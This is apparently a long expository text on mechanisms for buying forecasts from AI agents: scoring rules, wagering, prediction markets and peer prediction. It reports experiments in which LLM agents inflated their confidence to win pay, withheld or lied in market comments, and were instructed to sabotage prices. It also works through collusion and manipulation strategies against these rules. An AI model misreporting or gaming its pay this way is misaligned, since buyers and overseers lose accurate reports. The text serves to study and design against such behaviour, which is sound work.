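G is the benefit of being chosen. The *pivot charge* P is the value the other agents lose, according to their own reports, because this one takes part. The platform checks each contribution with probability ε, and z is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The variable y is 1 if the contribution proves relevant, v is the value of the place the agent won, and η sets the weight of the quadratic score S. Dividing by ε keeps the average payment the same as if the platform checked every contribution.

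For example, two agents compete for one place worth 1. One believes its contribution has a 0.60 chance of being relevant, and its rival reports 0.65. If the first agent reports 0.70, it wins the place and pays a pivot charge of 0.65 for an expected reward of 0.60. It also loses 0.01 in score (with η = 1), so the lie costs 0.06 in total. Under Boutilier's rule, the lie would cost only 0.01. Honest reporting is the best strategy under both rules, but with the pivot charge, an agent would have to make a larger calculation error before this lie looked profitable.

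Zhou and colleagues tested this on 200 web-search queries. Six agents (two each running Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) competed for two places per query. The researchers first recorded each agent's confidence, then asked for it again under different payment rules. In some conditions the agents also received a table of the expected payoff from every permitted report. The table did not mark the best report, and the agents still made the choice themselves.

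| Payment rule | Payoff table | Agents below the cutoff that lifted themselves over it | Queries where the honest ranking won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of being chosen only | no | 95.8% | not given |
| Benefit plus quadratic score | no | 51.6% | not given |
| Benefit plus quadratic score | yes | 75.3% | 0% |
| Boutilier's rule | yes | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited pivot scoring | yes | 0.8% | 85.5% |

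Without the payoff table, the agents raised their reported confidence by an average of 0.218 when their pay depended only on being selected, and by 0.070 when it also depended on the quadratic score. More agents exploited the quadratic score when they had the table, presumably because they could see which lies would increase their pay. Better reasoning may therefore make an agent more dishonest under a flawed payment rule.

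Boutilier's rule did slightly better than the new one at reproducing the honest ranking. The case for the pivot charge comes mainly from simulations in which an optimiser, rather than a language model, chose the reports. With perfect calculation, both rules produced the honest ranking every time. When Zhou and colleagues added noise to the calculated payoffs, 18.6% of reports changed the ranking under Boutilier's rule and 11.2% did under theirs. When the platform misjudged the benefit of being chosen by 5%, their rule produced the honest ranking 46.5% of the time and Boutilier's about 15%.

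In a second setting, six specialist agents diagnosed 50 database failures and competed for two places. The optimiser's reports led to a success rate of 90.7% under pivot scoring and 62.7% under the uncorrected quadratic score.

Checking fewer contributions saves money but makes payments erratic. At a 10% audit rate, the variance of payments was 15 times its full-audit level in the search task and 30 times in the database task. The platform audited nobody in more than half of the rounds. The chance of an audit also must not depend on what the agent reports. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that models that saw the payoffs overwhelmingly reported the truth when the chance of an audit was independent of their reports and suppressed information when it was proportional to them. Models that had to work out the incentive from a description of the policy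 told the truth much less often.

Audited pivot scoring assumes that the platform controls every side benefit, so it does not cover the insurer's commission. Zhou and colleagues also leave out collusion and agents that tailor the contribution itself to win. They do not require the payments to balance, so the platform may lose money.

### Wagers between forecasters

In a *wagering mechanism*, the forecasters put up the money. Each one reports a probability and stakes an amount on it, and those with better scores take money from those with worse. Lambert and colleagues introduced the standard version in 2008. Forecaster i, with wager wᵢ and score sᵢ, receives

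πᵢ = wᵢ × (sᵢ − wager-weighted average of everyone's scores)

The payouts sum to zero. A forecaster with fixed beliefs does best by reporting them, because its own score has a positive weight in the formula. It earns the same total if it splits its wager among ten accounts, so it gains nothing by creating false (Sybil) identities. According to *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016), no other deterministic family of rules is at once truthful, balanced, anonymous, normal (a forecaster does worse when a rival's prediction improves) and proof against Sybil identities.

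*Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012) shows that the incentive to report truthfully fails when forecasters coordinate their reports. Suppose three forecasters each wager 1, and two of them put the probability of a storm at 0.2 and 0.6. If those two both report 0.4, their combined squared error falls by 0.08 whether or not there is a storm. This guarantees them about 0.03 more in total, at the third forecaster's expense, and the buyer no longer learns that they disagreed.

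Wagers also pay little for ordinary forecasting skill. An honest seller of storm forecasts betting against a fraud that always reports 0.2 wins about 0.021 per unit wagered, so both would have to wager about 142 for the honest seller to recover its cost of 3. A fraud that understands this will not bet, and honest sellers with identical forecasts win nothing from one another, so somebody else has to add money. In *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022), a buyer posts its own forecast along with the task and pays for improvement, and sellers that score below the buyer get no share of that payment. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) notes that a platform can also subsidise wagers, or shift all payouts so that none is negative.

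Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, adapt the rule to language models. They want to use each model's wager as its weight in a combined forecast, but the standard formula makes the best wager either zero or the maximum. It can also distort reports when forecasters would change their beliefs after seeing what others reported. Their version is

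πᵢ = wᵢ × (sᵢ − bᵢ − cwᵢ)

where bᵢ depends only on the other forecasters' reports and wagers, and c is a constant that makes large wagers expensive. If a forecaster expects to beat bᵢ by A, its best wager is A/(2c), or zero if A is negative. Against rivals that always report 0.2, an honest storm seller has an expected advantage of 0.09 when its forecast indicates a storm and 0.02 when it indicates calm, so it wagers 4.5 times as much on storm days. The payouts no longer balance. For scores between 0 and 1, the platform can lose up to 1/(4c) per question.

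Luo and colleagues tested the rule with four small models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama3.1-8B, and the medical models Aloe and BioMistral-7B. For each model, they trained a small network to choose that model's wager from its internal state, and they left the model's predictions unchanged. The table gives accuracy when all four models answered the same questions.

| Test | Best single model | Equal weights | Wagers as weights | Weights trained centrally |
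|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 79.8% | 76.5% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.2% | 85.2% | 86.8% | 87.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 90.4% | 87.4% | 89.9% | 90.4% |

The wagers were almost as good as weights from a central system that could read every model's internal state. They helped most when one model had private information. In another test, Luo and colleagues gave one of several copies of Aloe the abstract of a relevant medical paper. With four copies, accuracy was 71.7% with equal weights and 87.0% with wagers. With eight copies, the figures were 67.2% and 87.1%. A copy with the abstract scored 87.6% on its own, so the combined answer kept nearly all of that copy's advantage.

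Confidence would have been a poor substitute for wagers. In a forecasting test designed so that evidence often made the right answer less certain, weighting models by confidence did worse than weighting them equally, because the uninformed copies were more confident.

The experiment fixed the models' predictions and trained only their wagers, so it included no attempts to mislead. It shows that wagers can reveal which model has more information. No one has tested whether models that choose their own reports would stay honest under the rule.

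### Sellers that cannot be made to pay

A scoring rule can be cheap for the buyer only if the seller has to pay when its forecasts score badly, but a seller paid through x402 keeps its money even when its forecast is wrong. Witkowski and colleagues point out that if payments can never fall below zero, the buyer cannot use an unbounded rule such as the logarithmic one. The buyer can still use the quadratic rule, but it becomes very expensive. Even without a commission, at the scale of 71 needed to make the seller work, the buyer pays about 63 on average.

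The shipper can do better by paying only for correct calls. The cheapest payments that get the seller to make a forecast and report it honestly are 25 each time a storm follows a warning and 6.25 each time calm follows no warning. These average 8 per voyage, still more than the 6.4 that the forecast is worth, so a shipper acting alone would rather go without it. Ten shippers on the same route could split the payment at 0.8 each. A deposit that the seller forfeits after bad forecasts would address the problem more directly.

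### Prizes for the best forecaster

Buyers often give all their business to whichever seller tops a leaderboard. This undoes the incentives of a proper score, because a seller then cares about its rank instead of its average score. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has probability 0.8 and another who believes it has probability 0.9. If both are honest, the first wins only when the event doesn't happen, which it expects 20% of the time. If it instead reports slightly more than 0.9, it wins whenever the event happens, which it expects 80% of the time.

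The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games said he did something similar. He modelled both the games and the other contestants' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of winning a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic way of choosing a winner makes honesty strictly best. Their alternative is a lottery. With n forecasters, each wins with probability

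1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where scores lie between 0 and 1. Each forecaster's chance of winning rises with its own proper score, so honesty is best. The cost is that luck matters a great deal. An honest storm seller would beat a fraud that always reports 0.2 only 52% of the time.

For a series of unrelated events, each event has its own lottery, and the prize goes to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster is almost certain to win if there are enough events. The honest storm seller would need about 1,500 voyages for a 95% chance of beating the fraud, while comparing total scores would take about 50 if both sellers kept reporting as before. The lotteries remove the motive to exaggerate, but a buyer who uses them to choose a supplier has to wait much longer.

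### Forecasts that change the outcome

A storm forecast is safe to score because hedging against a storm does not change the weather, but many other forecasts influence what they predict. If a seller warns that cargo on a route will be damaged and the ship takes another route, the damage never happens and a scoring rule penalizes the seller for a useful warning. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces the assumption that nobody influences the event to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. Xu and colleagues list such feedback among the open problems for AI forecasters.

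A forecaster may also shape events to make them easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and depositors read the prediction. In a simpler version of this example, a report of r makes the probability of a run 0.2 + 0.5r. The only report that matches the probability it produces is 0.4, and its expected squared error is 0.24. If the AI reports 0, a run still has probability 0.2, but the expected squared error falls to 0.20. The quadratic rule therefore gives a better expected score to a forecast that is 20 percentage points too low than to the accurate one.

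Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the best-scoring report is almost never exactly self-consistent. In their simulations, errors above 5 to 10% were common. For yes-or-no events, they can design rules that make the error as small as desired, provided the forecast's influence is limited, but this is impossible with three or more outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, and proposes a class of rules that deters it in a model with audits.

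Boeken and colleagues suggest asking for *conditional* forecasts, which give the probability of delay if the ship takes route A and the probability if it takes route B. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of route, each of these has a correct answer. But the shipper sees the result of only one route, and the seller can exploit this. Suppose a ship would be late with probability 0.4 on route A and 0.9 on route B. An honest seller sends the shipper to A and has an expected squared error of 0.24. If the seller instead claims that A has a 0.95 chance of delay and reports B truthfully, the shipper takes B, so the false forecast for A is never tested and the seller's expected error falls to 0.09.

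Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules generally fail in this way. They solve this for such decisions by paying the seller partly according to the buyer's payoff and adding a suitably scaled proper score. The seller then shares the shipper's loss if it steers the shipper into a delay. This works only if both sides can measure the buyer's payoff.

### Truth that arrives late

Between the sale and the outcome, someone has to hold the money and someone has to record the forecast. *Foresight Arena* keeps this record by having each agent publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its forecasts before a deadline and reveal the forecasts afterwards, so agents cannot copy one another or change their answers later. The scoring program reads the outcomes from an independent source, so neither side can misstate them.

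Judging a seller's skill requires waiting for many outcomes, because one result is weak evidence. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a forecaster whose squared error is 0.02 lower than the market consensus requires about 350 resolved yes-or-no forecasts. An edge of 0.01 requires about four times as many. A seller of daily storm forecasts would need almost a year to supply 350 results, and a seller of annual forecasts about individual ports would have to cover 350 ports to supply that many in a year.

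Under a proper scoring rule, honest reporting earns a seller the highest expected payment on each report, so the incentive does not depend on a long record. But a run of bad luck may bankrupt a seller with little cash, and a seller that can abandon its account before settlement may never pay what it owes. If no later event will settle a question, the buyer has to score the report against something other than the truth.

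## Markets in which agents trade on private information

A shipper that pays by outcome still has to find a forecaster and agree terms with it. It can skip this step by setting up a *prediction market*, where agents trade a contract that pays 1 if a storm strikes the route and nothing otherwise. Anyone who disagrees with the price can buy or sell. If the price settles at 0.5, the traders together think a storm is about as likely as not. The shipper can use the price as its forecast without knowing which trader had the buoy data.

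Without a subsidy, such a market may attract nobody. A trader who offers to sell storm contracts at 0.2 will find buyers mainly among those who know that a storm is coming. Uninformed traders therefore do best to stay away, which leaves informed traders with nobody to trade with. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, add that placing an order in a thin market reveals the trader's information with little chance of a gain. The usual remedy is an automated *market maker*, a program that always offers to buy and sell, funded by a sponsor who expects to lose money in exchange for the traders' information.

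### Hanson's market scoring rule

*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) builds a market maker from a proper scoring rule. Any trader may replace the current forecast. Once the outcome is known, the trader receives the score of its own forecast and pays the score of the one it replaced. Under the logarithmic rule, a trader who moves the probability of a storm from p to r receives b ln(r/p) if a storm comes and b ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it does not, where b is a number the sponsor chooses. Because each trader pays the score owed to the previous one, the intermediate payments cancel, and only the first and last forecasts affect the sponsor's total cost.

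Traders usually see this as buying contracts. If traders hold x storm contracts and y calm contracts, the market maker keeps a running total

C(x, y) = b ln(e^(x/b) + e^(y/b))

and charges each trader the change in C that its purchase causes. The price of the next storm contract is the slope of C, which is e^(x/b) / (e^(x/b) + e^(y/b)).

Suppose the shipper sets b = 24 and starts the market at x = 0 and y = 33.3, which puts the storm price at its usual 0.2. An honest forecaster has data that indicate a storm, so it believes the probability of a storm is 0.5.

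1. Before the trade, C is 38.6.
2. The forecaster buys 33.3 storm contracts. This makes x and y equal, so the price rises to 0.5 and C to 49.9. The forecaster pays the difference, 11.3.
3. If a storm comes, the contracts pay 33.3 and the forecaster gains 22. If the weather stays calm, it loses the 11.3.

The forecaster stops buying when the storm price reaches its own belief of 0.5, because the next contract would cost more than it expects the contract to be worth. Its expected gain is 5.4. On days when the data indicate calm, it buys calm contracts until the storm price falls to 0.059, for an expected gain of 1.9. The average over all voyages is just over 3, enough to cover the cost of forecasting.

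The shipper therefore pays about 3 per voyage for a forecast worth 6.4. The cheapest outcome payments for a seller with nothing to lose came to 8. The market is cheaper because the forecaster puts its own money at risk when it buys, and no one has to collect from it later. A fraudulent forecaster that trades on random warnings loses about 3.4 per voyage on average, but it would profit from selling the same warnings at a fixed price.

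The sponsor's possible loss is also limited. Chen and Pennock give the maximum as b ln N for a market that starts with equal prices on N outcomes. With a starting price of 0.2, the shipper could lose at most 24 ln 5, or 38.6, if traders became certain of a storm and were right.

A second forecaster with identical data finds the price already correct and earns nothing. This saves the shipper from paying twice for the same information, but two forecasters who each spend 3 cannot both recover their costs at b = 24. The shipper's competitors also benefit, since they can read the price for free. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats b as the amount a sponsor will pay for an answer and makes the same complaint that everyone receives the information one party buys.

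### When prices absorb what traders know

Trading can combine pieces of information that are useless on their own into a market price. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) identifies the condition under which this happens.

One of the paper's examples, adapted here to a storm, shows how trading can fail to combine what traders know. One trader knows whether the pressure is high or low, another knows whether the wind comes from the east or the west, and all four combinations are equally likely. A storm comes if the pressure is low and the wind is easterly, or if the pressure is high and the wind is westerly. Either fact alone leaves the probability of a storm at 0.5. If the price is also 0.5, neither trader has a reason to trade, even though the two facts together determine whether a storm will come.

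Ostrovsky calls a contract *non-separable* if such a trap is possible. That is, there are some starting probabilities and some price v such that every trader's estimate equals v whatever it has observed, while the contract's true value differs from v in at least one possible state. All other contracts are *separable*. The theorem covers traders who share the same starting probabilities, are neutral towards risk and can keep revising the price without limit before trading closes:

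- If the contract is separable, the price converges to the true value in every equilibrium, whether traders plan ahead or think only of their next trade.
- If it is non-separable, there are starting probabilities and an equilibrium for which the price does not converge.

The positive half holds because, under separability, some trader has a chance of observing something that moves its estimate away from a wrong price, and it could then profit by trading. If the price stayed wrong forever, that trader would be passing up the profit forever, which cannot happen in equilibrium.

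Contracts that pay in exactly one state, such as one that pays only if all three buoys show falling pressure, are always separable. But Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) point out that small changes in what traders privately know can destroy separability, and they propose restoring it by letting traders acquire more signals. The theorem also assumes that traders can work out what every earlier price implied about what others knew.

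### Three AI traders with private signals

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested whether language models can combine their private information by trading. Each market asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company's profits would exceed a million. The answer depended on three yes-or-no signals, such as whether sales in country A would exceed a million, and each signal had an even chance of being Yes. Three agents with £1,000 each took turns trading for three, six or nine rounds through Hanson's market maker, with the liquidity parameter b set to 100. All the agents knew how the signals determined the answer and which signals each agent had seen. The prompt also listed how far various trades would move the price, so that arithmetic errors would not affect the result.

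All four versions of the game use separable contracts, so in theory the price should reach the truth in each. Each agent sees one signal in the first three versions, and the two signals that "belong" to the others in the last. The table shows the price of Yes after each agent's first turn if everyone reasons perfectly, and the median final price of the correct answer in the first 1,772 markets.

| Version | The answer is Yes if | Actual signals | Correct answer | Price path with perfect reasoning | Median price of the correct answer |
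|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two signals are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | Yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | almost 1 |
| Medium | all three are Yes | Yes, Yes, No | No | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | almost 1 |
| Hard | all three are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | Yes | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | exactly two are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | No | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

The medium version is easier than the hard one because the third agent sees a No and knows the answer without help. In the hard version, it has to infer from the earlier prices that both other signals were Yes.

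The very hard version requires agents to learn from a price that does not change. The first agent sees two Yes signals, so the answer depends on the one it can't see, and it sets the price at 0.5. If it had seen two Nos, it would have set the price at 0. The second agent also sees two Yes signals and leaves the price at 0.5. If the third signal had been No, the second agent would have worked out from the first agent's price that the answer was Yes and raised the price to 1. It did not, so the third agent can conclude that the third signal is also Yes, which makes the answer No. This is a version of a well-known logic puzzle about children with dirty faces. The models could describe the puzzle when asked, but none appeared to recognise it in the game.

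Eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and some much weaker ones, played in January 2026 in eight teams of identical agents and four mixed teams. Some markets did much worse than the median, and in 30% of the very hard ones the price ended within 0.1 of the wrong answer. Weak teams tended to finish near 0.75 in both the hard and the very hard version, where the correct prices are 1 and 0 respectively, so some of their apparent success in the hard version was luck. People also struggle with this kind of inference. Galanis cites an analysis of 664 laboratory markets with human traders, which found that prices reflected less than half of the traders' private information.

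In April 2026 Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The next table compares them with the first wave. A market is "correct" if its price ended within 0.1 of the truth, "wrong" if it ended within 0.1 of the opposite answer, and "undecided" if it ended between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Version | Correct, January | Correct, April | Wrong, January | Wrong, April | Undecided, January | Undecided, April |
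|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.5% | 80.6% | 5.8% | 0% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Medium | 69.3% | 100% | 15.2% | 0% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Hard | 44.0% | 51.4% | 26.4% | 18.8% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Very hard | 18.7% | 16.7% | 30.3% | 10.4% | 37.6% | 66.0% |

The stronger models solved every medium market, but in the very hard version they mostly replaced wrong answers with indecision. Models have changed quickly since April, so newer ones may do better. Indecision is safer for a trader than a confident mistake, but it can still mislead the shipper. If the price stays at 0.5, a shipper that hedges above 0.3 would spend 30 on a hedge, even if the traders' combined information pointed to calm weather.

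The traders' losses are a bigger concern for anyone who wants to buy information this way. With perfect reasoning, each agent would have earned £25 on average, but agents in the first wave lost an average of £46. After adjusting for other differences, the first agent to trade lost about £58 and the second about £100, while the third gained about £20. Of the eight models, only Gemini 3 Flash made a profit. Real traders with these results would leave, or their principals would withdraw the money. An agent's profit rose with its own score on a general capability index and fell with the average score of the agents in its market, so an operator with a weak model may lose money even when its information is good.

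### Talking while trading

In half of the markets, agents could post public comments alongside their trades. This made no significant difference to accuracy, though the test could have detected a change as small as about 7% of the standard deviation of the error. Theory predicts no effect, because a trader whose information is missing from the price can profit from it whatever the others say. But theory also predicts that the price will reach the truth, and in the harder versions the price often did not, even though an honest comment from each agent would have settled the question at once.

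Each agent wrote public comments and also a private justification that only it could read in later turns. The private justifications averaged 83.5 words and the public comments 40, and the justifications were longer on average in 99% of markets. Galanis calls this information hoarding, but word counts are weak evidence of it, since a short comment can still state the agent's signal.

Better evidence comes from a second test, in which Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each comment revealed the agent's signal, withheld it or lied about it. Agents withheld and lied more in the harder versions. In a further 1,728 markets, the prompt summarised the first wave's findings, including that comments had no effect on accuracy. With this summary, the odds of a more deceptive comment were about 2.4 times as high, and accuracy did not improve.

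The secrecy doesn't seem to have been planned. Telling agents to maximise their profit over all rounds rather than only the current one made no clear difference. Agents were more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, when a market might end, even in nine-round markets, where round 6 was not the last. In nine-round markets, the first and second agents were no more open on their own final turns, when honesty could no longer hurt them. By the test applied earlier to bargaining agents, this looks more like poor play than strategic deception.

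### Buying a false price

Anyone can also trade to move the price. Suppose the insurer pays a forecaster in the shipper's market a commission of 5 per hedge. The forecaster's data indicate calm, but it buys storm contracts until the price rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and the shipper hedges. It expects to lose 2.4 on the contracts and gives up the 1.9 it could have made by trading honestly, so misleading the shipper costs it 4.4, less than the commission of 5.

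The manipulation fails if another trader has the same data and enough time to act. That trader can push the price down to 0.059 for an expected gain of 4.4, compared with 1.9 without the manipulation. The extra gain comes from the manipulator's loss. Manipulation is most dangerous just before trading closes, or when no other trader has a forecast.

A manipulator with enough money can keep buying as other traders push the price back down. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 100 well-informed traders and one "whale", a trader with a large share of the money in the market. The traders followed fixed mathematical rules and were not language models. They received noisy but independent signals of the true probability of an election outcome, and bet according to their beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk. The whale always valued the contract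 at 0.6, about 0.1 too high.

The whale needed roughly 40% of the money before the error became substantial. A simple calculation explains the size of the error. If every trader's order is proportional to its budget times the gap between its valuation and the price, then buying and selling balance when

price error = whale's share of the money × whale's valuation error

A whale with 40% of the money and a valuation error of 0.1 moves the price by only 0.04. The 40% threshold therefore applies only to a whale that exaggerates modestly. In the storm market, where the price is normally 0.2, a whale that acts as if a storm were certain has a valuation error of 0.8. By the same formula, it would need only about 12.5% of the money to lift the price to 0.3 and trigger the hedge. This figure is rough because the formula approximates how traders choose their orders.

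Well-informed traders profited from the whale's presence. Prices recovered more slowly when traders updated their beliefs slowly or relied heavily on the market price as evidence. Prices oscillated when herding was very strong, but moderate herding made little difference.

Real markets may correct themselves less readily than simulated ones. Galanis cites a field experiment in which researchers shocked prices at random in 817 prediction markets and could still detect the effect after 60 days. Galanis also tested different starting prices and found no average effect on AI traders, but the test was too imprecise to rule one out.

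In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, trade on questions about common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer. They instructed some copies to bet against the truth. With nine such saboteurs and one honest agent, the market favoured the right answer on about 59% of questions, compared with 44% when the same agents debated instead. Sabotage is cheaper in a debate because agents can argue for a wrong answer without betting on it.

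Accuracy rose to 75% when the saboteurs declined to trade against a strong price. Begin and colleagues take this as a sign that the cost of moving the price deters attackers. That cost deters an attacker that wants to make money in the market, but not an agent whose commission exceeds its trading losses.

### Counting one signal several times

Even honest traders can push a price too far if they mistake copies of one signal for separate evidence. Suppose a buyer thinks two outcomes equally likely and pays for a signal that is right 70% of the time. The odds in favour of the signalled outcome become 7 to 3, so the buyer should be 70% confident. If it buys the same signal from three resellers and treats them as independent, it multiplies the odds three times:

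(7/3)³ = 343/27 ≈ 12.7

Odds of 12.7 to 1 correspond to 93% confidence. The second and third purchases added nothing, so 70% is still the right figure.

Counting the same signal twice can make a worthless signal harmful. The 60% accurate storm warning, for example, should never lead to a hedge. But a shipper that hears it from two resellers and counts it twice puts the probability of a storm at 0.36, and spends 30 to avoid an expected loss of 27. A shipper whose hedge costs 60 rightly ignores one copy of the 80% accurate warning, but two copies raise its estimate to 0.8, so it hedges. This can happen even if every reseller is honest and none of them knows about the others.

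In a market, the first trader with the 80% warning moves the price from 0.2 to 0.5. A second trader who bought the same warning should recognise that the price already includes it. If the second trader instead treats the warning as new evidence, it moves the price to 0.8, and a third moves it to 0.94. These later trades lose money on average, which eventually penalises the mistake, but the shipper has already acted on the price. The practical defence is to ask where each signal came from, since the price doesn't show this, but resellers may prefer not to say.

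### Errors that models share

Sellers can duplicate one another's mistakes without copying anything, because they may run the same model or models with similar training. The standard adjustment compares the average of N correlated forecasts with the average of independent ones. If every forecaster's error has the same variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. The average is therefore as precise as that of

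N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. If ρ is 0, all N count. If ρ is 1, as with the three resellers, they count as one. For anything in between, N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, however many forecasters the buyer pays.

In Begin and colleagues' markets, the errors of honest copies of Llama had a correlation of 0.70, so ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more agents did not improve accuracy. Markets with 5 to 40 agents got 66% to 70% of questions right, compared with 70% for a single agent.

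They traced much of the correlation to *preference training*, the stage at which developers adjust a model towards answers that raters prefer. They compared models before and after direct preference optimisation, a common method of preference training. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to ten agents.

| Model | Error correlation before | Error correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Ten agents worth, before | Ten agents worth, after |
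|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Tulu 3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Princeton version | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% | 3.8 | 1.5 |

The proposed explanation is that preference training concentrates a model's answers on one response, so copies of the model that used to give different answers now give the same one. The Princeton comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because that model was barely better than chance before the training, and near-random guesses have little in common.

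The results imply that a buyer should not pay for ten copies of a trained model, but not that it should prefer untrained models, since accuracy rose in all three cases. The experiment gave agents no private information to trade on, and it used questions about popular misconceptions, on which models are especially likely to share mistakes.

Models from different companies also make correlated errors on forecasting questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2. As a rough guide, a buyer that hears the same 70% signal from three sources this correlated should be about 73% confident, rather than the 93% that would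 be justified if the sources were independent.

Part of any such correlation arises because some questions are harder than others. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separated the random part of the error from the rest by repeatedly asking 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. The random deviations in one model's repeated answers to the same question were practically uncorrelated, so averaging removes them. But the models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Averaging cannot correct these errors because the models missed the same questions in the same direction.

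A buyer could try to choose models that err differently. Begin and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between models from different families, which makes ten agents equivalent to 2.2 independent ones instead of 1.4. Giving copies of one model distinct roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Studies disagree on how much a model's origin matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more similar errors among models from the same developer or with the same architecture, while the study of numerical estimates found no clear difference between families. The 2025 study also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so shared errors may become a bigger problem as models improve.

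Giving agents different data may help more than using different models. A wagering experiment by Luo and colleagues showed that one copy with extra data can improve the performance of a whole group of otherwise identical models. A shipper choosing between a different model that reads the same buoys and the same model with access to new buoys should probably pay for the new buoys.

The same ceiling applies when a buyer asks several models to judge a report rather than make a forecast, because models that all agree may share the same mistake. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that if judges' errors have a fixed positive correlation, the independent evidence they provide stays below a limit, however many judges the buyer adds.

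## Payment by agreement with peers

Scoring rules and prediction markets cannot pay out on a question that no later event will settle, such as which of two contracts is more clearly worded. The shipper's agent can still ask several sellers and pay each one according to how its answer relates to the others', a method economists call *peer prediction*.

The storm warning is a good test case for payment by agreement, though it doesn't need it, because the weather eventually shows who was right. Suppose instead that the shipper never learns whether a storm struck, and that two sellers forecast every voyage. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

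### Why paying for agreement fails

Paying sellers whenever their answers match, which is the obvious rule, can reward false reports. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows this with an example from product reviews. A product is good or bad with equal probability, and reviewers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. After a bad experience, a reviewer should still expect the next reviewer to have a good one, with probability 0.54. A reviewer paid only for matching will therefore hide the bad experience.

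Their scheme pays for prediction instead:

1. Each reviewer reports only whether the experience was good or bad.
2. A central program that knows the probabilities works out what the report implies about another reviewer. A report of "bad" implies a 54% chance that the other will report "good", and a report of "good" implies 71%.
3. The program applies a proper scoring rule, such as the logarithmic one, to that implied forecast and the other reviewer's actual report. The score is the first reviewer's pay.

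After a bad experience, a reviewer earns −0.69 on average by reporting honestly and −0.75 by falsely reporting "good". Honest reporting is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. The reviewer doesn't have to calculate anything, but must trust the program's probabilities and believe that the other reviewer is honest. Adding a fixed fee can make the payments positive.

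### Two storm sellers and a copied cue

For the storm sellers, a convenient version pays each of them the logarithm of a ratio:

payment = ln [ P(the two reports together) / (P(first report) × P(second report)) ]

The probabilities are calculated assuming both sellers are honest. This scheme is the logarithmic version of Miller and colleagues' scheme, shifted by an amount that depends only on the other seller's report, so it gives each seller the same incentives.

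| Reports | Probability if both are honest | Probability if unrelated | Payment to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both warn | 0.16 | 0.102 | 0.446 |
| One warns, the other is silent | 0.32 | 0.435 | −0.307 |
| Both silent | 0.52 | 0.462 | 0.117 |

Two honest sellers each expect a payment of 0.16 × 0.446 − 0.32 × 0.307 + 0.52 × 0.117, or about 0.034. This average is the *mutual information* between their reports, a measure of how much one report reveals about the other. Neither seller gains by lying if the other is honest. For example, a seller whose forecast indicates a storm expects 0.069 from warning and −0.095 from staying silent. If both sellers skip the forecast and warn at random on 32% of voyages, each expects −0.034.

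Suppose both sellers ignore the weather and warn whenever the last two digits of the voyage number are below 32. Their reports contain no information about storms, but they always agree. Each seller therefore expects 0.32 × 0.446 + 0.68 × 0.117, or about 0.22, which is more than six times what each would expect from honest reporting.

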